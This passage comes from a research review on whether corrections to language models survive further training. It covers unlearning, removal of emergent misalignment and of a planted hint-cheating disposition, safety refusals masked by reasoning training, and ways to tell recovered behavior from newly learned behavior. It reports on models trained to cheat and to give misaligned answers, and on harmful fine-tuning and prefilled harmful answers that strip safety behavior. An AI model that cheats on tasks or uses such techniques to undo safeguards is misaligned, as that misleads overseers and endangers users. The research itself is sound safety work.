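| Corrected by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All three corrected models ended up less misaligned than the original model did after the same training, which matters for deciding whether they recovered the old fault or learned it anew. The PEARL result also held beyond the eight questions. On 48 other prompts, the PEARL model's misalignment rate rose from 1.6% to 2.0% after 18,000 examples, while the fine-tuned model's rose from 4.7% to 10.4%.

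Training on unrelated reasoning problems brought back almost none of the misbehavior. The rate for the fine-tuned model fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and the rates for the models corrected by reinforcement learning or PEARL changed by about one answer in 800. The cheating model showed the opposite result, so a developer who sees one correction survive harmless training can't assume that a correction for a different fault will survive it too. The eight questions contain no coding cues, so this test could have missed misbehavior that appears only in prompts resembling the insecure-code data.

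### A behavior that stayed at zero

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a correction after which the unwanted behavior didn't appear at all. They first trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two traits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on the documents alone, the models showed little or no sign of either trait. When the team then fine-tuned them to explain science in Ducky's style, with no mention of friendship, the models also began encouraging users to let their friendships fade.

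Across three characters and two models, this kind of fine-tuning brought out the second trait in 23% to 93% of answers. Models that hadn't been trained on the documents didn't show the trait at all after the same fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues call the link between the traits a behavioral coupling.

Hahm and colleagues next used NPO to unlearn the second trait before fine-tuning the model on the first. The model still learned the first trait, but the second stayed at 0% for all three characters. This unlearning looks far more durable than the corrections to the cheating model, but the test was milder because they trained only on the linked trait, never on examples of the unlearned behavior. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on knowledge, NPO also looked thorough at first, but retraining on similar questions undid almost all of the unlearning.

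A result of 0% also has a margin of error. With no cases in 100 independent answers, the true rate could still be about 3%. These 100 answers came from ten questions asked ten times each, so the margin is probably wider.

The developer also has to know about the unwanted trait in advance. Whether the trait appears depends on the fine-tuning data, so a tester who tries only one harmless dataset could easily miss it. Another character was an alien who studied quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. When a model trained on the documents was fine-tuned to show an interest in quantum mechanics, it also showed the aim of conquest. Fine-tuning for an interest in chemistry brought out that aim in only 10% of answers, and fine-tuning for an interest in artificial intelligence brought it out in none. Across all three characters, fine-tuning on similar but unlinked traits brought out the second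 trait in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% for the linked trait in the same model.

### Safety behavior that came back

Further training can also suppress behavior that developers want to keep. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) examined whether reasoning training had removed the safety behavior of four open-weight reasoning models or only masked it. The models gave harmful answers to between 23% and 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test.

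New prompts gave some evidence of masking. When the team added examples of refusals to the prompt, one model's rate of harmful answers fell from 45% to 23%, but its score on school math problems dropped from 92% to 81%. The team then switched off the parts of two models that seemed most specific to reasoning, and harmful answers became much rarer. Switching off a random 20% of the neurons did not have this effect.

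Their remedy trains a small set of added weights for 300 steps. For harmful requests, it pushes the model's activations toward those of the copy with its reasoning parts switched off. For reasoning problems, it keeps the activations close to what they were. Harmful answers fell to 0% or 1% on JailbreakBench in all four models, and scores on two mathematics tests fell by no more than two points. Harmful answers also fell from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one. The models tested on harmless requests that sounded dangerous still answered nearly all of them, so they hadn't started refusing everything.

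Li and colleagues conclude that the safety behavior was present in the model all along. They used only a small amount of training and gave the model no example refusals to copy, which supports their conclusion. But the activations they used as a target came from prompts with an added reminder not to produce harmful content, so the training could have taught the model some of the refusal behavior.

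Three of the four reasoning models belong to the R1-distilled series, which Li and colleagues themselves describe as not built on safety-trained models. It isn't obvious what safety training was left in them to reactivate, although Zhang and colleagues note that some models show refusal-like behavior before any safety training. The fourth, OpenThinker-7B, did start from a safety-trained model, so its fall from 43% to 0% is the best evidence among the four that reasoning training had masked the refusals rather than removed them.

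The same caution applies to the earlier refusal experiments. A high rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning shows that a model no longer tends to refuse, but whatever produced the refusals may still be in its weights.

### What to report

A tester should report how often the behavior occurs in the original, faulty and corrected models and after reactivation, and should describe the grading. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that scored 5 out of 5 for harm, Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more, and Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

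The choice of judge can matter as much as the threshold. In the insecure-code experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and graded the main test. He and colleagues therefore had three other models grade the answers, to check that the corrected models hadn't merely learned to score well with GPT-4o-mini. PEARL did best with all three. But one of them, Nemotron-3-Nano, marked 13.0% of the original model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

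The number of examples doesn't fully measure how much training a model received. He and colleagues planted the cheating with three passes through 2,000 examples, 32 at a time, which makes about 188 updates to the weights. Targeted reactivation with 2,000 examples used a single pass, 128 at a time, or about 16 updates. Because the original model received about twelve times as many updates, comparing the number of examples gives only weak evidence that the corrected model was harder to corrupt. The learning rate matters too. At five times the usual rate, 2,000 targeted examples substantially weakened every correction to the cheating model. A report should therefore give the number of passes, the batch size (examples per update) and the learning rate as well as the number of examples.

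A test report should also show how often the behavior occurs at several points during fine-tuning, because further training on bad data doesn't always make behavior steadily worse. After correction with one version of gradient ascent, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 32.1% of the time, slightly more than before the correction. After 2,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate fell to 12.7%, then climbed to 23.1% by 18,000. Measuring only at 2,000 examples could have suggested that training on insecure code reduces misalignment. Gradient ascent had probably damaged the model's general ability, and the first few thousand examples repaired some of that damage while also teaching misaligned behavior.

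For this reason, the tester needs to measure general ability at every point on the curve. When He and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone on Qwen3-4B, training collapsed. The model's accuracy without a hint was only 25.1%, and it still cheated on 74.8% of the questions it could otherwise answer. After training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, its cheating rate was 5.2% and its accuracy without a hint had doubled to 50.8%. A tester who looked only at the cheating rate might conclude that this training had removed a disposition to cheat, and would miss that it had also repaired a badly damaged model.

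## Why behavior and knowledge come back

Knowing why so many fixes don't last would help developers predict whether a new one will. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Fine-tuning may leave an ability intact and add only a thin layer over it. It may change little beyond the first few words of a reply. The much larger body of earlier training may pull the model back toward its old behavior. The lost material may also share parts of the network with material the model kept. More than one explanation can be true at once.

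### A thin layer over an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small language models to count letters in a string, almost always the letter "a", then fine-tuned them to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

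new answer = g(f(input))

If fine-tuning only adds a wrapper, deleting the wrapper should restore the old ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons (the network's individual computing units) let the model count a's again and made it worse at counting b's. The old answer should also still exist inside the model, and a simple probe could read the number of a's from the activations. Finally, the old ability should return quickly with retraining, but it returned only modestly faster, after about 3,000 steps, compared with about 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count b's and was then trained to count a's. A higher learning rate sometimes made the old count harder to read from the activations, so fine-tuning doesn't always leave an ability intact.

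Jain and colleagues also trained models to write short children's stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop using twists, then retrained them to use twists again. Before retraining, most of the fine-tuned models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories. One fine-tuning method reduced the share to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are whole sixteenths, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, which would make these gaps two and four stories. The loss is better evidence, and in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

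### Changes to the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They measured the probabilities that Llama-2 and Gemma gave to each successive word of the same harmful answers, before and after safety training. The probabilities differed far more on the first few words than on later ones.

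A change to the opening can be enough because a model that has begun to refuse usually goes on refusing. Making the untrained Llama-2 start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that training updates stay concentrated on the opening because, once it is in place, later words produce little training signal.

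This account predicts that a safety-trained model will often continue a harmful answer that someone else has started. Llama-2's chat version did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of such an answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. It also predicts that harmful fine-tuning will change the opening of an answer first, and it did. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most on the first few words.

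Those are only correlations, so Qi and colleagues also protected the opening of the response. They changed the fine-tuning loss to tightly limit changes to the first five tokens and loosely limit changes to later ones. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. With the new loss, the model still learned harmless tasks, such as summarizing conversations, almost as well. This is good evidence that the opening matters, but the method works as a defense only when the developer controls the fine-tuning.

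The researchers also trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, the same idea that PEARL applies to cheating. When given 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model continued it only 4.5% of the time. It also held up better under harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo the training, so shallow changes can't fully explain why behavior comes back.

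Newer training methods change behavior further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe words between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports changes that continue through the reasoning and the final answer. Even when a model continues a harmful answer, its internal state may still reflect the harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), this signal grew stronger further into a reply, but it was clear only when researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

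The account fits refusals better than it fits some other dispositions. The cheating model studied by He and colleagues started using the hint only partway through an answer, so a correction that changed only the opening words would have missed the cheating.

### The pull of earlier training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. In the comparison, the amount of training data corresponds to stiffness, so pretraining is a very stiff spring and safety training a weak one. When further training disturbs the model,

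size of a dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same value for every dataset

If a model saw a thousand times as much pretraining text as safety data, further fine-tuning should damage its fit to the safety data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity."

The rule comes from treating the model as a program that compresses text, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. The proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets together and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. Developers actually train on one dataset after another, with safety data near the end, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

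In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model at different points in fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. Part of the gap may arise because the earlier copies write more predictable text, which would lower the loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

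The second experiment tested how quickly further training reverses earlier training. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that saw more examples in the first stage started out better but deteriorated faster in the second, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behavior. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some fine-tuning examples contribute more to the reversal than others, especially those that the safety-trained model predicts badly.

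Elasticity predicts that a model will return to how it behaved just after pretraining, which need not include a fault that someone planted later. Results from He and colleagues fit this prediction fairly well. They corrected two models by fine-tuning, and unrelated training then moved both closer to the original model's behavior. Elasticity might also explain why Deeb and Roger could remove recently taught birthdays more easily than facts from pretraining.

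### Features shared with what the model keeps

If a network uses some of the same weights for two facts, training on one can affect the other. This is hard to observe in a large model, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks, whose weights a person can read.

A typical network receives 16 true-or-false inputs and must output whether at least one of four clauses holds. One clause might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. Each clause stands for a concept. In the first layer, some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of particular clauses, and others suppress false alarms.

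The team made networks forget one clause while still recognizing the others, using gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the old one on examples that don't involve the forgotten clause. The team then measured how far the clause's encoding had changed, on a scale where 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before and 1 means the directions are unrelated. After gradient ascent the distance was at most 0.002, so the encoding was almost unchanged even though the network no longer recognized the clause. After distillation the distance was about 1, so the old encoding was gone.

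Kodama and colleagues next fine-tuned the networks and counted a clause as recovered once a network recognized at least 80% of its examples. The table shows how often this happened within 60 rounds of training, with the median number of rounds in parentheses.

| Unlearning method | Trained on the forgotten clause | Trained on other clauses only | Trained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7) | 46% (37) | 100% (9) |
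| Task vectors | 100% (10) | 83% (14) | 100% (10) |
| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% |

In these networks, no two clauses used the same input. When clauses did share inputs, training on the other clauses restored the forgotten one more often, as the shared-features account predicts. The forgotten clause came back in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in every run after task vectors. Distilled networks recovered in only 6% of runs.

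The distilled network never saw examples of the forgotten clause, so it is close to a never-trained reference. It took 17 rounds to learn the clause, while the network treated with gradient ascent took 7, a saving of 59% by Ebbinghaus's formula. But the distilled networks also failed to learn the clause when its examples were mixed with the others. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new encoding doesn't easily accommodate another clause, so slow recovery here reflects difficulty in learning as well as missing knowledge.

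### Reversal or random drift

Gradient ascent and task vectors had barely moved the weights, so almost any small disturbance might have made the forgotten clause recognizable again. Alternatively, training on the other clauses might have pushed shared weights back toward their old values. To tell these apart, Kodama and colleagues looked at the weights connecting each neuron to the inputs of each clause. They compared the change made by unlearning with the later change made by fine-tuning, and split the later change into a part parallel to the first and a part at right angles (orthogonal) to it:

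parallel share = length of the parallel part ÷ length of the whole change

Suppose a clause has two inputs, and undoing the unlearning requires adding 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second. If fine-tuning adds 0.6 and 0.8, it moves the weights straight back, and the parallel share is 1. If it adds 0.8 to the first and subtracts 0.6 from the second, it moves them at right angles to that direction, and the share is 0. For changes in random directions, the share averages about 0.42 for a clause with four inputs and 0.29 for one with eight.

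After unlearning with task vectors and fine-tuning on other clauses, the average share for the forgotten clause was between 0.99 and 1.00. After gradient ascent it was 0.98 or 0.99, though for the other clauses it fell as low as 0.77. Random drift would be very unlikely to produce such high values. The share would also be 1 if fine-tuning had pushed the weights further in the direction of unlearning, but the clause's return suggests that they moved back. Another possible reason for the high values is that all the inputs of a clause play the same role, so unlearning and fine-tuning may both tend to change their weights by similar amounts. That would make the two changes parallel even if fine-tuning were not specifically restoring the old encoding.

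*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) found a similar process in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities such as people and places. The models in the study represent each entity by a list of numbers used for every fact about it. Deleting a fact shifts those numbers and makes the model worse at other facts about the same entity. Later training on those other facts moves the numbers back, which repairs the damage but also restores the deleted fact. A model retrained without the deleted facts also regained some by inferring them from the rest of the graph, but the unlearned models regained more.

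The evidence in language models is less direct. Yoon and colleagues found that questions of the same form restored forgotten names better than questions on the same topic. They also compared the gradients, which are the directions in which each set of questions would push the weights. The gradients of the same-form questions were closer to those of the forgotten questions, as one would expect if the same-form and forgotten questions shared features.

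If shared features cause relearning, unlearning that avoids them should last longer. *RepSelect* (2026) tests this by limiting the changes to directions specific to the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the average probability of the correct answer to hazardous biology questions from 16.0% to 2.0%. Relearning raised it only to 3.8%, and training on general biology text only to 2.1%. NPO is a poor comparison because it had lowered the probability only to 13.7% before relearning. Still, the result agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that changes to widely shared directions are the easiest to reverse.

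### A theory of how alignment changes during fine-tuning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to describe mathematically how fast good behavior disappears and returns. They begin with the probability that a model gives an acceptable reply, and show that each small step of fine-tuning changes it by an amount that depends on two forces:

change ∝ P(acceptable) × P(unacceptable) × (driving force + rebound force)

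The driving force comes from the new training data. It is positive if the data resemble the model's acceptable replies more than its unacceptable ones. The rebound force comes from the model's current habits and tends to oppose whichever kind of reply dominates. In the simplest case, with one-word replies and no similarity between words, it is

rebound = −P(acceptable) × C(acceptable) + P(unacceptable) × C(unacceptable)

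where C measures how concentrated that kind of reply is on a few wordings. To calculate it, take the probability of each wording among replies of that kind, square it and add up the squares. If 90% of a model's replies are acceptable and all of them are the same stock refusal, C is 1 and the first term is −0.9. If they are spread evenly over ten wordings, C is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the term shrinks to −0.09. The theory therefore predicts that varied safety training will last longer.

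Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary safe answers, or safe answers in ten styles. Models trained on less varied answers started out equally safe but lost their safety faster, even when the later training data was harmless. Zhang and colleagues compared stock refusals with natural responses, and their results agree only partly, since the natural responses were clearly more durable in just one of three models.

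The theory also predicts that earlier training still affects a model after the behavior has gone. The team trained models toward a behavior, reversed the training until the behavior returned to its original rate, then repeated the first training. Models that had received more of the first training relearned faster. This happened with safe answers, positive or negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment, so a model whose misalignment seems to be gone may still become misaligned again more quickly.

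They also found the trace in the model's token probabilities. In one run, Gemma was first trained on safe answers for 1,024 steps. After the reversal, it gave harmful answers about as often as it originally had, but it assigned each token of those safe answers a probability about 40% higher, on average, than the original model did. Elasticity alone doesn't explain why the size of this trace depends on the amount of earlier training.

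These experiments test the theory's predictions without measuring the forces, which would be impractical in a large model. The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning on limited data and assumes that the way training on one text affects others stays fairly stable. Huang and colleagues don't know whether this holds at industrial scale. They suggest that the theory could explain how knowledge acquired through fine-tuning returns after gradient ascent or NPO. It doesn't cover knowledge from pretraining or methods such as RMU that act on activations.

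### From two-layer networks to large models

Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Nobody can locate a concept such as "pathogens" in a large model's weights the way they could locate a clause in their two-layer networks. Barez and colleagues note that understanding of models' inner workings has lagged behind the models' abilities. The two-layer networks show that a network can stop recognizing something while its encoding stays almost intact, and that training on other material can restore the recognition. Hu and colleagues' experiments make it likely that something similar happens in language models.

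The success of distillation is harder to extend to language models. Clauses with separate inputs give no information about one another, but a language model can often infer a missing fact from related ones. A distilled language model might therefore recover a fact by inference even if no trace of the original encoding remained.

Fine-tuning also may not always restore old behavior by reversing the change that removed it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights had been permanently edited to include a steering direction that changed their behavior. Fine-tuning could weaken the effect, yet across 20 runs it reversed at most 0.79% of the change to the weights. It altered the weights more along the steering direction than along random directions, but almost none of that movement was back toward the original weights, so the old behavior must have returned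 by some other route. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that larger changes to the weights tend to go with greater resistance to relearning, but a tester who finds an edit still in place can't conclude that the behavior will stay away.

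## Telling recovery from new learning

A behavior that returns after fine-tuning may have survived in the weights, or the model may have learned it again from the fine-tuning data. Both can happen in one run, and the tester can't tell them apart from a higher score alone.

Say a model answers 30% of the questions on a forgotten subject before fine-tuning and 60% after. If a model that never studied the subject goes from 30% to 50% with the same fine-tuning, then about 20 of the 30 points are probably new learning. In general,

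excess recovery = (treated model's score after − before) − (reference model's score after − before)

Fazel and colleagues use this formula for facts deleted from knowledge graphs and call the result leakage. They needed it because their retrained reference also regained some of the deleted facts. They contrast this with TOFU, where a retrained language model regains nothing about the invented authors under harmless fine-tuning. A tester therefore has to run the reference rather than assume it will regain nothing. A suitable reference is hard to get, since it should share everything with the treated model except the knowledge in question.

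### Fine-tuning on retained data only

One easy precaution is to leave the forgotten material out of the fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues did this with image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and then had them unlearn 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. After unlearning, the classifiers labeled about half of the 500 correctly, as did a model retrained without those photographs.

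The team then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%, an excess recovery of about 50 points. Both kinds of model had the same chance to learn from the retained photographs, so the difference must come from the earlier training. The effect appeared with many different unlearning methods.

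The unlearned and retrained models behaved alike on typical photographs, because a model can recognize an ordinary airplane from the thousands of others it has seen. A test built on such items is unlikely to detect leftover memory, and the same is presumably true of facts a language model could infer from the knowledge it keeps. Before running the test, it is worth checking that the reference model gets a fair share of the items wrong.

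### Models with matching outputs

Two models that both score 50% may still differ in many ways, any of which might affect how fast they learn. To address this, Lee and colleagues matched the models' outputs, not just their accuracy. In their Korean experiment, the bilingual model still relearned Korean faster than the English-only model it was matched to.

They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It had the same teacher as the bilingual model and ended up with nearly the same outputs, but it had never been trained on Korean. When they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the third learned at close to the English-only model's speed. The two imitators differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from those weights. The experiment with multiplication and division gave the same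 result.

A single learning rate might suit one model better than another, so Lee and colleagues ran the fine-tuning at several rates and, for each number of steps, compared the best result each model had reached. The models ranked in the same order at every rate.

They then blurred the starting weights by degrees:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the imitator starts as the unlearned model. As α rises, less of the old network survives, so the imitator needs more training to repair the damage. Higher settings therefore needed more computing, but they produced models that resisted relearning better. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computing. Destroying more of the old weights removed more of the head start, which is further evidence that the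 head start was in the weights.

An imitator trained from random weights could also stand in for a never-trained reference when nobody can retrain the model without the material. However, training an imitator takes a lot of compute, and it can pick up any unwanted behavior its teacher still shows. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher treated with RMU still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. Its imitator resisted relearning less than the imitators of better teachers did.

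### Familiarity with names and question forms

A model that was never trained on a subject lacks the names, the vocabulary and the usual form of the questions as well as the facts. It may learn slowly because it has to learn all of these. A treated model that relearns faster than such a model may therefore have retained the names and not the facts.

Zhou separated the two with 576 invented facts and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One fact is that something called Myrorak has the element zoridium. Each fact went through three different histories:

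| History | What the model read |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Exposure-matched | Myrorak has a certain registry code; some other entity's element is zoridium |
| Wrongly taught | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

The exposure-matched model's training data contained both words equally often but never together. Zhou rotated the facts between runs so that each one was used in all three histories, which rules out the possibility that the learned facts were easier. Zhou then trained all the models on a stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. Finally, Zhou retaught each fact with two sentences that were the same for every history.

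The main measure was the log-odds of the right answer among the eight possible ones:

log-odds = ln(probability of the right answer ÷ probability of the other seven)

Averaged over measurements in the first 16 updates, learned facts gained 0.177 more in log-odds than exposure-matched facts, so their odds grew by an extra factor of about 1.19. Wrongly taught facts gained no more than exposure-matched ones (a difference of −0.002). Practice answering questions about Myrorak's element gave no measurable advantage unless the answer had been right. Zhou warns that this comparison mixes two effects, because a wrong answer may also interfere with the right one and cancel some of the benefit of practice.

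Learned facts reached 90% probability about 0.69 updates sooner than exposure-matched ones. Facts the model had never seen in any form took 3.7 to 4.0 updates, so the difference is about 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact. This percentage is less reliable than the log-odds result because its denominator comes from a separate set of facts. It also counts updates to a fixed target, so it may partly reflect the learned facts' higher starting probability.

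Forgetting was only partial, so the learned facts still had a lead of about 0.4 in log-odds before reteaching. The main measure uses gains, which subtracts each history's starting point, but a model with a lead might also improve at a different rate. To check this, Zhou plotted each fact's savings against its initial lead and estimated the savings at zero lead. The estimate was positive in all three runs, but few facts may have had a lead near zero, in which case it relies on extrapolating the fitted line.

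The advantage peaked around the second update and had almost gone by the sixteenth, so a test that first measured after 50 steps would have missed it. Random variation between models was also larger than Zhou's plan allowed for. Zhou had planned to compare histories only when the models' output probabilities were at most 0.03 apart, but two models with the same history and different random seeds were already 0.040 apart, so no pair could have met the condition.

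The tester can also use comparable facts that the treated model has never seen as the reference, which takes less work than using a second model. Ebbinghaus similarly compared an old poem with a new one. Zhou first discarded every candidate fact whose chosen answer the model already ranked first. These made up 12.6% of the total, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight answers. For real knowledge, comparable facts are harder to find, and a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference in memory.

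### Models that never had the knowledge

Developers can keep a subject out of a model by filtering it from the pretraining data. Unless the filter missed something, the model never learned the subject, so a recovery test that indicates hidden knowledge of it has given a false positive.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material on hazardous biology out of a language model's pretraining data. The filtered model resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The University of Oxford (2025), which took part in the research, equates that amount of text to up to 25,000 papers. O'Brien and colleagues note that existing safeguards added after pretraining fail within several hundred steps or fewer. A tester hopes to see this pattern, in which models with suppressed knowledge recover it in a small fraction of the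 steps that a model without the knowledge needs to learn it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2 models, which treat a protein as a string of letters and learn to fill in missing letters, with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins or their close relatives did worse on viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought them level with unfiltered models for less than $80 of computing.

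The two results are closer than they sound. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps used about 30,000 tokens each, while Maiwald and colleagues used about 262,000 per step. A common estimate of the arithmetic in training is

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Fine-tuning a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens therefore takes about 13 billion billion operations. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 billion billion to recover fully on the hardest group of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the language model's fine-tuning run would cost about 50 dollars. Up to 10,000 steps were enough to restore its lost performance. So "resistant" and "recoverable for under 80 dollars" describe roughly the same amount of computation. A tester can't use either figure to judge whether another model is recovering an old ability or learning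 a new one, unless that model is similar in size and has had the same training.

The protein study also shows how easily a test can go wrong without a proper reference. Suppose a tester assumes that anything a model regains within 500 steps was already in its weights. In the protein model with 650 million parameters, performance on influenza A had caught up by the first measurement, at 500 steps. For the viruses that infect bacteria, together with unclassified ones, catching up took about seven times as much computing or more. The model had seen none of these viruses before, so the tester would have wrongly concluded that it had hidden knowledge of influenza A but not of the others.

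Comparing the data needed for recovery with the data used in the original pretraining is no better. The unfiltered models were pretrained on about 315 billion tokens. Viral proteins and their relatives made up 4.8% of the entries, so they probably accounted for about 15 billion of those tokens. The filtered models caught up within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. By Ebbinghaus's formula that is a saving of about 90%, even though these models had no earlier learning of viral proteins to recover. They had already learned a lot about proteins in general, and the fine-tuning data was concentrated on viral ones.

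Even training on retained data alone can give a false positive. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest models on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, then tested how well the models ranked mutations in viral ones. The filtered model's rank correlation with the measurements rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before this fine-tuning. A tester could wrongly conclude that most of the viral knowledge had been there all along.

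But the unfiltered model also improved. The reported figures imply that the same fine-tuning raised its correlation from about 0.257 to 0.305, so the gap between the two models shrank only from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by roughly a fifth. Much of the 63% came from learning to rank mutations, which helps with any protein. Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained classifier stayed flat because the retained photographs contained little information about the unusual ones, whereas a filtered model may learn much more from the data it is given.

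Recovery speed also depends on model size. In the protein study, full recovery on the hardest group took under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations with 150 million parameters and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ with 650 million. Part of the increase arose because a larger model needs more computation per token. Larger models also needed more tokens in total because filtering had left them further behind, even though they improved faster per step. A tester who can retrain only a small reference model therefore can't simply scale up the speed measured on it.

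Unlearned models can give a false positive too. In *UNO*, image generators that had unlearned a handwritten digit started to produce it again. This would have looked like recovery if the retrained model hadn't learned to produce the digit faster.

### Repair of a damaged model

When further training repairs a model that unlearning has damaged, its score on the forgotten subject may rise only because its general performance is improving. For example, a model that answers four-option questions with gibberish scores 0%. If some training on ordinary text gets it to pick an option every time, it will score about 25% by guessing, without knowing anything about the subject. He and colleagues saw a similar effect after using gradient ascent on their cheating model. Fine-tuning it on cheating examples restored its ordinary accuracy while also teaching it to cheat.

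Repair is less of a problem when the test is for specific facts that nobody could guess. Training on unrelated text can't supply a person's date of birth, so if a damaged model recovers many such dates as its general ability returns, they were already in the weights and the model couldn't produce them because of the damage. The confusion is worst for abilities and dispositions, because a model has to write coherently before it can, for example, cheat or give persuasive bad advice.

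Ataee and Triantafillou offer one way to spot general damage before the recovery test begins. They measure how much unlearning has shifted the weights' sensitivity to three kinds of text: the forgotten material, related material that the model should keep, and general text. They then take the ratio

globality = shift for general text ÷ larger of the shifts for forgotten and related text

A model is classed as "globally destructive" if the ratio is at least 0.75 and the shift for general text is more than 1%. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 0.24 ÷ 7.05, or about 0.03, so RMU's effect was concentrated on hazardous biology, hacking and neighboring topics.

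The ratio misses some damage. Another method, Obliviate, shifted the weights' sensitivity by less than 1% on all three kinds of text, which counts as no real change. Yet the model's perplexity rose by about 70% on Wikipedia text, against about 10% on the hazardous text. Fine-tuning that model would repair its general command of language, whatever else it did. RMU, by contrast, left Wikipedia text alone but badly harmed the model's command of permitted biology. A tester should therefore track both general text and related permitted questions during fine-tuning. Repair is a likely cause if scores on permitted and forgotten biology rise together, but not if only the scores on forgotten biology rise.

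Damage can also make two models look alike. In one attempt to deepen forgetting, Zhou trained a model on wrong answers at a high learning rate, which made its accuracy on the learned and exposure-matched facts almost equal. But accuracy on both had fallen to about chance, and the model's perplexity on the training stream had risen to about 1,900. Zhou discarded the run because savings can't be meaningfully measured in a model that has stopped working.

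The most direct control is to apply the same unlearning procedure to the never-trained reference before fine-tuning it. This causes similar damage in the reference, so the rise in its score after fine-tuning includes the same kind of repair. The control requires another unlearning run, and the procedure may not damage both models equally, so researchers still need to check both models' general scores.

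### The cheating model as a worked example

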